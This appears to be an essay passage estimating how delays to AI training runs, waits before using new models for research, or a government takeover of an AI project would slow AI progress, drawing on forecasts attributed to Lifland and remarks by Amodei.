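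Delaying a training run sets AI progress back by less than the length of the delay, because research continues in the meantime. Researchers can still test ideas, improve existing models through reinforcement learning and use those models to write code, presumably with some of the chips that would have trained the new model. They can then apply what they learned to the training run when it starts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, likewise consider a limit on pretraining useful but weaker than other ways of slowing AI down.

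Restrictions on the research itself have larger effects. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, even as progress accelerated, this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is a third as long as the training delay, but it recurs with every model and keeps the best tools from the people and AI systems doing the research.

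These estimates come from a model that was recently wrong by a wide margin. Before METR's assessment, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The exact number of days therefore deserves little trust, but the reason for the small effect doesn't depend on it. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks can greatly affect which company has the best model while hardly changing when a given capability arrives.

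A takeover would set the project back this little only if the researchers kept their chips, their experiments and their access to current models. If officials locked everyone out for six weeks while they checked backgrounds and computer systems, the project would lose nearly all of that time, about 17 times the loss from Anthropic's delay in the model. A government in a hurry could therefore postpone the next big training run until it had a secure site, and let the researchers keep working where they were until then.
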